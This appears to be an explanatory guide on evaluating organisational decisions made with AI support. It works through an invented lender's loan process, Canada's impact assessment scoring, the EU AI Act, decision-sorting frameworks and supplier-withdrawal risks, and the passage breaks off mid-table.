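# How organisations evaluate decisions made with AI support

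## What an AI-supported decision is, and the four questions asked of it

An *AI-supported decision* is a choice an organisation makes using the output of an AI system, which may inform the choice, rank the options, recommend one, settle the choice or carry it out. Banks make such choices about loans, employers about job applicants, hospitals about patients and retailers about prices. Evaluating one means working out whether the organisation should keep using AI to make it, and on what conditions. More organisations now face that task. Across the countries that have data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier, according to OECD figures cited in *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article by the company executive Tony Bader.

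The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the AI system in its own decisions. The *supplier* is the outside company that provides the model, or the product built on it. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, such as an applicant or a patient. A *reviewer* is an employee who sees the AI's output and can accept or change it. The *decision owner* is the named person above the reviewers who has authority to change or stop the use of AI in the decision and is accountable for the results.

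An invented lender receives 20,000 loan applications a year from sole traders, people who run a business in their own name. A supplier's model recommends approval or refusal for each one, and one of 10 loan officers decides. Each officer handles 2,000 applications a year, compared with about 1,050 at the same volume when there were 19 officers, before the AI. In a 1,600-hour working year, the most time an officer could spend on each application has fallen from about 91 minutes to 48, before allowing for meetings, phone calls and other work.

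### How AI enters a decision

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions apply to a department when a system makes the final decision and also when it only gives an officer a score or summary along the way, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Most uses of AI in organisations fit one of five arrangements.

| How the AI enters | Example | If no person acts |
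|---|---|---|
| It supplies information | A benefits officer reads an AI summary of a claimant's file before judging eligibility | There is no decision |
| It recommends | The invented lender's model marks an application "refuse" and a loan officer decides | There is no decision |
| It ranks options or sets the default | A screening tool passes the strongest CVs to the interview stage | Applicants lower on the list get no interview |
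| It decides, subject to review | A fraud system freezes a bank account and an analyst watching the alerts can lift the freeze | The freeze stands |
| It acts alone | A bank's system refuses a customer a higher credit limit in real time | The refusal stands, and nobody was in a position to stop it |

The right-hand column applies a test from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which separates a human *gate*, without which the process produces no decision, from a human *switch*, which can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. An older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" only one step below "the human has a limited time to veto", but Baum and Laux treat the person's role in each as different in kind. If reviewers at a gate fall behind, decisions are delayed, whereas at a switch they take effect before anyone has reviewed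 them. The test identifies the person's place in the process but doesn't assess how well they do the job, so a compulsory signature is a gate even if it has become routine.

Ranking systems are hard to classify by level of autonomy. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, uses the OECD's four levels: human support (the system is a tool), human-in-the-loop (a person approves each case), human-on-the-loop (a person monitors and can intervene) and human-out-of-the-loop. Its coding rules treat an automatic threshold applied to every output as out of the loop. A CV filter therefore sits at two levels, because a recruiter reads the shortlisted applications but nobody reads the ones the filter removed. An evaluator who watches the recruiter will see only the shortlist.

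*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs in three domains, uses a different grouping. It describes AI as an assistant in healthcare, an arbiter in finance and a manager in management work, where staff organised their actions around its output by default. That grouping reflects how the work feels to staff, but the five arrangements in the table are more useful to an evaluator because each can be checked against the process as it runs.

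Some automation falls outside the definition. Canada's rules exclude a system that applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, because the system does not replace human judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar line in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). When a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, the shop makes the decision and its till only applies the rule. The guidance was still a draft when the law firm Arnold & Porter reviewed its status in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and a statutory code with more legal weight is to follow.

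### Formal approval and real influence

A loan officer at the invented lender signs every refusal, so each one is formally a human decision, however much or little the officer shaped it. Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the choice, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to work done with AI. An organisation can leave formal authority unchanged while the system's output comes to determine most of the outcomes.

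An AI system can affect the result of a decision even when it only supplies information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) lists what managers hope to gain from such systems: sorting incoming cases, generating options, condensing long material, and exploring trade-offs in conversation. Each of these changes what the decision-maker sees. Suppose an AI summary of a trader's accounts records a loss in the spring but omits the flood that closed her shop. The loan officer may read the summary carefully, reason well from it, and still refuse the loan because of the omission.

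In company strategy, the same problem arises with the list of options. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), an essay by the strategy director Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, observes that a person can test three possibilities rigorously and never ask whether those were the right three. The essay gives no data on how often this happens. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (2026), a non-peer-reviewed review of 62 works, lends it some support, reporting that algorithms in some firms filter options, rank priorities and strongly shape final decisions.

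*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that for an approval to count, the person giving it must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and have real power to override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be blamed for an outcome they could not control. The paper deals with research teams but states this condition generally. The ICO's draft adds that the reviewer needs training in the system's limits and must step in before the decision takes effect. The law firm Reed Smith, in *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, many organisations that claimed human review were doing it inconsistently or superficially.

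EU law can treat a score as a decision even when another organisation formally makes the final choice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score which "plays a determining role" in this way is itself an automated decision under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally could not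 give one because it did not have the information.

The ruling concerned a score from an outside agency, while the invented lender runs a purchased model in its own process, so the ruling does not automatically apply to it. The same factual question still matters, which is how often the final outcome follows the machine's output, and why.

### Evaluating the decision and not the model

Most technical assessments start from the model and report its accuracy or its error rates for different groups of people. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) warn against the *framing trap*, a term from Selbst and colleagues for treating a model's score as though it described the whole decision process around the model. Their case is an AI recruitment tool in a municipality. They point out that an accuracy figure cannot explain why a candidate was rejected, because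 the rejection came from a process that also involved criteria, competing candidates and the people taking part.

The same model can be harmless in one decision and dangerous in another. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* gives the example of a system that can safely spot a discrepancy in an invoice but is unsuitable for changing a supplier's payment details. At the invented lender, the same model with the same error rate could choose which files the officers read first, where a mistake delays a trader by a few days, or decide which applications to refuse, where a mistake denies her the loan. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that a system's influence in an organisation can increase without any change in its technical capabilities, because that influence depends on the rules and habits that determine how its output is used in decisions. For example, a manager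 who starts asking officers to justify every departure from the recommendation gives the model more influence without changing the software.

Under the Canadian guide, a department that applies an existing system to a new population of clients, or uses it to deliver a different service, must treat it as a new system and update its impact assessment. Routine maintenance and security patches do not trigger this requirement. Evaluating the decision takes more work than testing the model, because one model test can serve every deployer but the decision must be evaluated again for each use. Model tests are still useful evidence, since a deployer that knows the model performs poorly on seasonal businesses knows which cases to check. However, they don't show whether an officer would catch the error.

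An evaluator also has to decide whether to assess a single case or a class of decisions, such as all the lender's loan refusals. For a single case, the evaluator uses one trader's file, the model's output and the officer's reasons to judge whether the lender should have refused her. For a class, the evaluator uses rates over thousands of files to judge whether this way of deciding works. Neither evaluation can replace the other, because a sound process produces some wrong refusals and a careless one gets many right. Baum and Laux point out that a weekly audit of logs can improve later decisions, but the decisions it examines have already taken effect. For the same reason, occasional spot checks do not count as human involvement under the ICO's draft, although they are a reasonable way to monitor a class.

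The invented lender needs the class view because its officers could each miss a fault that affects many traders. Each percentage point of wrong outcomes is 200 traders a year. A fault that affects one application in 500 would reach 40 traders a year, about four for each officer, and no officer is likely to recognise four scattered files as a pattern. The class also needs to include both approvals and refusals. An evaluator who studies only refusals will miss every bad approval, and one who relies on repayment data will miss every bad refusal, because refused traders have no loan to repay.

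### The four questions

Organisations evaluate an AI-supported decision by asking how far they depend on the AI, whether people control the decision and can contest it, whether the AI gives a competitive advantage, and who is accountable for its effects.

*Dependence* is the degree to which the organisation would be unable to make the decision well if it lost the AI or its supplier. A deployer limits it with a *fallback*, a tested way of making the decision when the AI is unavailable.

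*Human control* is a reviewer's real ability to notice a wrong output and change the outcome. The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the AI's recommendation. A low rate can come from an excellent model or from inattentive reviewers. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know how often reviewers are right without the AI (their *unaided accuracy*) and how often they accept a wrong AI output (*over-reliance*). *Contestability* is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, and a lender can be strong on human control but weak on contestability, or the reverse. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* likewise distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the organisation is deciding, from human *intervention*, which happens afterwards, when someone asks a person to look at an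 automated decision again.

The question about advantage is whether the organisation gains a *durable advantage*, meaning a gain over competitors that remains after they can buy the same AI. The invented lender bought its model from a supplier who can sell it to others, so lower staff costs alone may not be a durable advantage. Dobra-Kiel also worries that firms which rely on the same models will come to share blind spots and make their mistakes together.

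Responsibility concerns who answers for the effects, and the decision owner's authority to stop the AI matters more than their job title. An executive quoted by ITPro says, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The owner's name goes into the *decision record*, the document stating what was evaluated, the findings, the verdict, its conditions and its owner.

People can depend heavily on AI for a task and still control it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that participants in a task review rated 151 of 455 AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI, and that people selected the final goal in 144 of those 151. These figures are self-reported, and selecting a goal is only part of controlling a result. In decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern (55.4%) was that the AI proposed and a person selected. Under this arrangement, a person's formal influence can most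 easily differ from their real influence.

Improving the answer to one of the four questions can worsen the answer to another. The invented lender saves money by employing 10 officers instead of 19. Without the model, 10 officers working at the old pace would clear about 10,500 applications a year, a little over half of what comes in. The cut also took away much of the time officers would need to catch wrong recommendations, and their names still go on the refusals, although somebody else set the staffing. Rehiring all nine would let the lender manage without the model and give reviewers their time back, but it would eliminate the saving. Buying a more accurate model might not improve control. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites a result that managers who want staff to put effort into judging cases may have reason to withhold a more accurate AI, because delegating to it weakens their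 incentive to make that effort. With 14 officers, the lender would give up four of the nine saved posts and could clear nearly three-quarters of its applications without the model. Whether that is enough depends on how much a late answer would harm a sole trader.

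## Choosing a framework and sorting decisions by stakes

Evaluating one type of decision thoroughly takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the invented lender tests its loan decisions by having officers re-decide 200 past files without seeing the model's recommendation. At 48 minutes a file, that takes 160 hours, a tenth of one officer's working year. Doing the same for 30 types of decision would occupy three of its 10 officers for a whole year. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. To match effort to risk, an organisation needs a list of its AI-supported decisions and a rule for sorting them.

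### Listing the decisions

The list should have one line for each decision, not one for each AI system, because a single system can have several uses. A software inventory would show a general chatbot as one licence, but officers at the invented lender might use it to summarise a trader's bank statements, check whether an expense is tax-deductible and draft the refusal letter. All these uses belong on the line for the loan decision, next to the supplier's model. The same chatbot may appear again on the line for deciding which late payers to telephone first.

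The Government of Canada's scope guide applies to any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and it covers advice to officers as well as final decisions. A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action therefore counts, but a chatbot that directs clients to government websites or a tool that summarises a news article for colleagues does not. A pilot counts once its outputs affect real clients. A company needs a wider test, because this one would leave out choices about which market to enter or which product to drop, where dependence and competitive advantage matter a great deal.

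A customer service chatbot belongs on the list if its answers can change what a customer pays or claims, but it can stay off if it only points people to the right form. IESE Insight's *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business* recounts a 2024 case in which a chatbot had given a passenger wrong fare information. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost.

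Purchase records will not reveal chatbots that staff use through free or personal accounts. A better method is to sit with the people who make a decision and go through a recent case from start to finish, noting every tool they used. The invented lender has only 10 loan officers, so it could do this with all of them. Managers should promise not to punish anyone for what they find, or officers will have a reason to leave out the chatbot.

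Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions, set out in full in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), contains most of the details worth recording on each line:

- what the system produces, and what part that output plays in the decision
- who developed the system and who configured it
- what share of clients it covers
- whether the organisation can reverse the effects, and how long they last
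- whether staff have a non-automated alternative if the system is unavailable for a long time
- who the authorised decision-maker is, and how a client can challenge the outcome

The questionnaire also has a field for the advantages the department expects from automation. A company should give the expected gain in figures here, so that someone can check it later. If nobody can fill in the decision-maker's name, the evaluator can report that as a finding.

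### Sorting by ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing by Sebastian, Weill, Haskamp and vom Brocke from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), offers a simple way to sort the list. Its AI Decision Matrix has two dimensions. *Ambiguity* is how clearly the data determines the answer. *Risk* is the consequence of getting the decision wrong, including how hard it is to reverse. Together they produce four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents in operation in early 2026. An *agent* here is an AI system that can plan and carry out a task in several steps with little human involvement.

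| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended approach | Example from One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate | Selecting groups of customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Manage: leaders set limits and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable: staff experiment and correct mistakes | Generating campaign ideas and content |
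| Strategic | High | High | Lead: executives decide with AI analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The briefing also divides each decision into three activities. *Framing* means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. *Acting* covers gathering information, comparing options, recommending or authorising one, and carrying it out. *Learning* means monitoring the results, keeping someone accountable for them and updating the process. The division is useful because AI can take over one activity while people keep another. In a routine decision, people do the framing in advance, AI does most of the acting and learning, and a process owner watches for unusual patterns. In a strategic decision, executives are responsible for framing and learning, and AI helps only with acting.

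One NZ's customer service shows how this works for a consequential decision. AI agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app. Leaders framed the decision by setting a non-negotiable limit, which was never to get a customer's price wrong. The company used that limit to choose which interactions to automate and which to leave with a person, and it introduced each agent to a small group of customers before extending it. It deploys no agent without a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance manager working in the AI team looked after it day to day.

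In the marketing example, the decision changes type. One NZ's teams began by using AI to draft campaign content, which people could correct before anyone outside saw it. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end, adapting them to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR describes this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions that raises new questions about governance. The network example is harder to reconcile with the matrix. The briefing classifies the decision as strategic and human-led, but also reports that One NZ has gradually introduced more closed-loop automation, in which the system acts on its own analysis. Either some of these network choices are less ambiguous than the label implies, or One NZ has automated more than the classification allows.

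The evidence for the matrix is 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews can show how senior managers think about dividing work with AI, but not whether the matrix improves decisions, because nobody compared companies that used it with companies that did not. The researchers also do not report checking whether two managers would put the same decision in the same box. Their statement that companies which "get this right" will move faster and reduce risk is a prediction. They interviewed no customers, and One NZ approved the material about itself.

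A more practical difficulty is that MIT CISR defines risk mostly by the impact on the company. It describes a high-risk decision as one with significant financial, operational or reputational impact if wrong. Suppose the invented lender wrongly refuses one trader. The lender loses the interest on one loan, while the trader may lose her business. If the lender counted only its own loss, it could rate such refusals low-risk and automate them. An organisation that uses the matrix for decisions about people should therefore rate the harm to the affected person separately and use the higher rating.

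Other schemes sort decisions by how suitable they are for AI. IESE Insight recommends five criteria from a 2019 paper by Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh: how specific the objective is, how well someone must be able to explain the decision, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the organisation needs an answer and how often it makes the choice. The criteria help a manager choose between leaving a task to the system, taking turns with it, and treating it as one adviser among several. They don't include the harm a wrong answer would do. A loan decision with a clear objective, thousands of cases and a need for speed would suit full automation on every criterion except explanation. The criteria are therefore more useful after an organisation has sorted its decisions by stakes.

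### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's federal government replaces the manager's judgement of risk with a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must complete it before they start using an automated decision system, and the score determines their duties. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, which produce a *raw impact score* of up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of those points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. A further 41 questions produce a *mitigation score* of up to 77 points for measures such as consultation, bias testing, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge decisions.

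The department deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

Suppose the invented lender borrowed the tool, which anyone may reuse under an open licence, and scored 90 points for risk:

- Raw score: 90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is level III.
- Mitigation needed for the deduction: 80% of 77 = 61.6, so at least 62 points.
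- Score after the deduction: 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%, which is level II.

With 61 mitigation points the lender stays at level III, and with 62 it drops to level II. The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is near a boundary. For example, a system that starts at level III can reach level II only if its raw score is between 51% and about 58%.

Moving down a level removes duties. The table lists the main duties from the Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), with the score ranges from the current tool.

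| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Review by experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
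| Explanation | General, published | Reasons to each refused client | Reasons to each refused client | Reasons to each refused client |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Canada amended its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current tool refers to different section numbers from those in the draft, so the adopted text is not identical to the draft, and a department should check its exact duties in the directive in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 version already required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It required no special approval at levels I and II.

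In the worked example, the lender gains 62 points for its safeguards and no longer has to have a person make the final decision, although the harm to a wrongly refused trader has not changed. Many of the mitigation questions concern whether a process exists, such as a log of overrides or training on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, so a department can earn the points without showing that officers catch errors. An organisation that borrows the tool would do better to set its duties by the raw score and use the mitigation questions as a list of work to do.

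Another odd result of the weighting is that impact and the type of decision together contribute at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, which is level II. A harmful decision reaches level III only if the data, the project or the technology adds points as well. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so on risk questions a department can score lower because it knows less about its system. A company should instead give an unknown answer the highest risk score until someone finds out.

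The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a workload of claims lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department received no deduction from the raw score, and the system was at level I, so it needed no expert review.

Early users of the tool found the score less exact than it looks. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written soon after the launch, reported criticisms that a questionnaire is a limited form of evaluation and that the score is open to interpretation. It also noted that departments had by then submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The score determines which duties apply to a department but not how well the department must perform them. According to openparliament.ca, a speaker in Canada's Parliament who had worked on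 the directive said that people trying to follow it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses instead of assigning a score. The uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, except when the purpose is fraud detection. A sole trader is legally a person and not a separate company, so the invented lender's model would very probably be high-risk if the lender operated in the EU.

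A supplier can argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it does not materially influence the outcome, for example if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. This exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so describing the lender's model as an aid to the officer would not exempt it.

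The Act divides duties between the supplier and the deployer. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that, among other things, the people who oversee a high-risk system need the competence, training and authority for the job. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use the system. In it, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

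The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates for safety. A lender choosing a system now should expect to use it under these duties, because lending systems often stay in place for years.

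A list is quicker to apply than a score and harder to manipulate. But two uses on the list can differ greatly in their stakes, and a harmful use that nobody thought to include gets no extra scrutiny. For example, the list may omit the invented lender's ranking of late payers for telephone calls, even though a wrong ranking could lead to a trader being called every day.

### What the frameworks cover

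Other instruments are mainly for managing AI across an organisation and do not sort individual decisions. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. The US standards institute NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with recommendations grouped under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. All three leave the organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

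Australia has an impact assessment tool for government agencies. Its accountability section, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, recommends that agencies define who is ultimately responsible when AI recommends an outcome, decide whether the decision-maker can override or disregard the output, and keep records of the decision-maker's reasoning. Those records help people contest decisions later. In the EU, an expert group drew up the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in 2019–2020. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) use its seven requirements to train engineers and ethics reviewers.

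The table compares the frameworks on the four questions. "Partly" means that a framework touches on the subject but does not give an organisation enough to answer the question.

| Framework | Dependence | Control and contestability | Durable advantage | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR matrix | No | Control yes, contestability no | No: benefits predicted, not assessed | Yes: a named owner |
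| Canada's assessment and directive | Partly: a question on a non-automated alternative | Yes | Partly: expected benefits to the department | Yes: a named senior official |
| EU AI Act, with rights assessment | Partly: technical robustness | Yes: oversight and complaints | No | Yes: duties for supplier and deployer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Partly: controls on suppliers | Partly: reporting of harms and concerns | Partly: benefits, but not against competitors | Yes: roles and top management |
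| NIST framework | Partly: plans for failures in third-party systems | Yes: oversight and appeals | Partly: business value and benefits | Yes: documented roles |
| Australia's tool, accountability part | No | Yes: override, and records that support challenges | No | Yes |
| ALTAI | Partly: technical robustness and safety | Partly: human agency and oversight | No | Yes |

As one might expect, the public frameworks in the table mostly cover control and responsibility and leave out competitive advantage, and none of the instruments covers all four questions. Public frameworks can still cover benefits. Canadian departments, for example, state what they hope to gain and compare it with their current performance targets. But a government department has no competitors, so it doesn't need to consider whether its gains would last if others bought the same system. Frameworks that protect the public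 also have little reason to include this question, since a trader whom the lender wrongly refuses does not care whether the refusal gave the lender an advantage.

Public frameworks also address dependence more than this expectation suggests. Canada's questionnaire has a field for the consequence of not deploying the system, and one option is that the department could not deliver the service at all. This is close to a measure of dependence, although departments first answer it when staff may still know how to do the work. The 2023 directive also separately required planning for the system being unavailable, but the November 2024 draft left this out.

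An organisation therefore has to combine instruments. The invented lender could use Canada's questions for control, contestability and responsibility, extend the single question on alternatives into a proper test of its fallback, and assess advantage separately. It should not merge the four into one total, because a large cost saving would then offset weak control and a reader of the total could not tell.

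Whichever framework they use, evaluators still have to judge what belongs under which heading. Prégent and Grinbaum found in early pilots that participants struggled to match the problems they had spotted to the relevant ALTAI requirement. Profiling of employees, for example, can come under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, depending partly on the evaluator. Critics of such checklists also warn that people take a completed form as proof of compliance. Prégent and Grinbaum respond by having groups of up to seven argue about which problems are most serious. An organisation could do something similar when sorting decisions, by having two people place each one separately and then discuss any disagreements.

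### Placing the invented lender and setting the depth of review

The invented lender's loan decision does not fit neatly into one type in the MIT CISR matrix. There is little ambiguity about a trader with three years of steady accounts, but two careful officers could reasonably disagree about the trader whose shop flooded. The risk is high in both cases once the lender counts the harm to the trader. The decision is therefore consequential when the accounts are steady and close to strategic when they are irregular. In a strategic decision, a person should lead and the AI should only supply analysis. That approach suits the irregular case, even though "strategic" is an odd word for one small loan.

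This suggests dividing the officers' time differently. Suppose 400 of each officer's 2,000 applications have irregular accounts. If officers spend 36 minutes on each of the 1,600 steady files, they have about 96 minutes for each irregular one, slightly more than they had for every file before the AI. The lender should pick out irregular files with a rule that anyone can check, such as a trading gap of more than two months. If the supplier's model selected them, it would also determine which of its own recommendations get careful review.

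Under Canada's assessment, the lender is at level III on its raw score of 53%, or level II if it earns the deduction for mitigation. Level III fits the decision better because a refused trader may lose business that a later loan cannot bring back. The lender should therefore keep the level III duties whatever its mitigation score: an officer decides, an outside expert reviews the process, each refused trader gets reasons, and a senior executive approves the system.

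Under both frameworks, a person should stay closely involved. The matrix gives this result because some files are ambiguous, and Canada's score gives it because of the system's overall risk. When frameworks disagree, the stricter result is the safer default, since it adds some review time, while the looser one could leave a serious fault unexamined.

The tier determines how much work the evaluation involves. For the loan decision, the lender should examine all four questions, test officers on past files without the model, test its fallback, and set a date for the next review. For choosing which late payers to telephone first, a named owner could check a sample of the rankings every few months and see whether some kinds of trader get more calls than their debts justify. For choosing which customers to mail about a new product, an owner and a short note each year would be enough, provided nobody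 uses the same selection to set loan terms. Even in this lightest tier, the lender should record who owns the decision and what would move it up a tier.

### How sorting goes wrong

An organisation can avoid a thorough review by calling a system "advisory" and pointing to the person who signs off the decision. Sometimes the label is accurate. The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that ranks candidates, where a recruiter goes through every score, profile and response and consults other material such as CVs before deciding. This counts as meaningful human involvement, so the UK's rules on automated decisions do not apply. But the same ICO material cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Staff could use the same tool in either way.

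*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU data protection guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement". Canada's wider scope avoids this problem, and an organisation can get the same result by assuming, when it chooses a tier, that nobody will correct a wrong output. The invented lender would then rate its model by what happens to a trader if the model wrongly marks them "refuse" and no officer corrects the error. Evidence that officers catch errors should go in the evaluation itself, where someone can test it.

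**Splitting one decision into small ones.** Suppose the lender automates four steps: checking the applicant's identity, estimating her income, placing her in an affordability band and comparing that band with the size of the loan. Each step looks minor and wrongly stops 1% of the suitable applicants who reach it. Reviewers who assessed each step separately would find an error rate of 1% and might recommend the lightest tier for all four. If the errors are independent, the four steps together wrongly stop 3.9% of suitable applicants. That would be about 790 traders a year if all 20,000 applicants were suitable.

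Canada's guide closes this gap by including any system that makes one decision in a series leading to the final one. The list of decisions should likewise have a single line for the outcome the trader experiences, with the steps listed beneath it. Reviewing the steps separately still helps to find where an error starts, as long as the tier is assigned to the whole decision.

A tier can become wrong even when the software stays the same, so it needs regular review. Canadian departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at level III or IV, handle large volumes, affect many clients or operate in a quickly changing environment.

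These triggers would not cover an important change at the invented lender. When it cut its officers from 19 to 10, the model's functions and scope stayed the same, but each officer had about half as much time to notice a mistake. If the lender reviewed its tier only after software changes, it would not have reviewed it again until the next scheduled date. Changes in staffing, in the time allowed per case and in how managers treat overrides should therefore also trigger a review.

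The scoring method can change too. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, while the current one has 65 and 41. Levels from the two editions are not directly comparable, so an organisation that borrows the tool should record which edition it used and rescore its decisions when it changes edition.

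## Dependence on the AI supplier

The invented lender could cut its loan officers from 19 to 10 only because another company supplies a model that speeds up their work. That company can withdraw the model, change it, raise its price or restrict who uses it. To find out how this would affect loan decisions, an evaluator maps the chain of companies behind them, counts the decisions that depend on each company, measures how long a switch takes, tests the fallback and checks the contract. Events in 2026 give realistic figures for how much warning a customer gets.

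### Withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Customers received no notice. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls 18 days later, and customers regained access on 1 July. Few organisations can have relied on a three-day-old model for an important decision, but a similar order could cut off a model that a lender has used for a year.

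OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave more warning. It set 14 October as the date for removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Companies whose software calls the model directly, through an *application programming interface* (API), could keep using it. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still had no API shutdown date on 1 December. OpenAI suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as one replacement in Codex. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed of the company's notices, shows that OpenAI then set 23 December as the target date for retiring Sol from Codex too. A team that switched to Sol in mid-October would have had about ten weeks before it had to move again.

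The third case was a dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX over Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, bought Cursor in August. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November because it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It also refused to supply future models. On the planned cutoff date, OpenAI extended access without giving a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then called Grok Build. For the 11 weeks before the planned cutoff, Cursor's customers had to plan for losing access to OpenAI's models.

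### Mapping the chain and counting decisions

Suppose the invented lender's supplier rents a general model from a developer instead of training its own. The supplier's lending tool reads a trader's accounts, sends them to that model, and turns the answer into "approve" or "refuse". The lender has a contract only with the supplier.

| Link | At the invented lender | How the lender could lose it |
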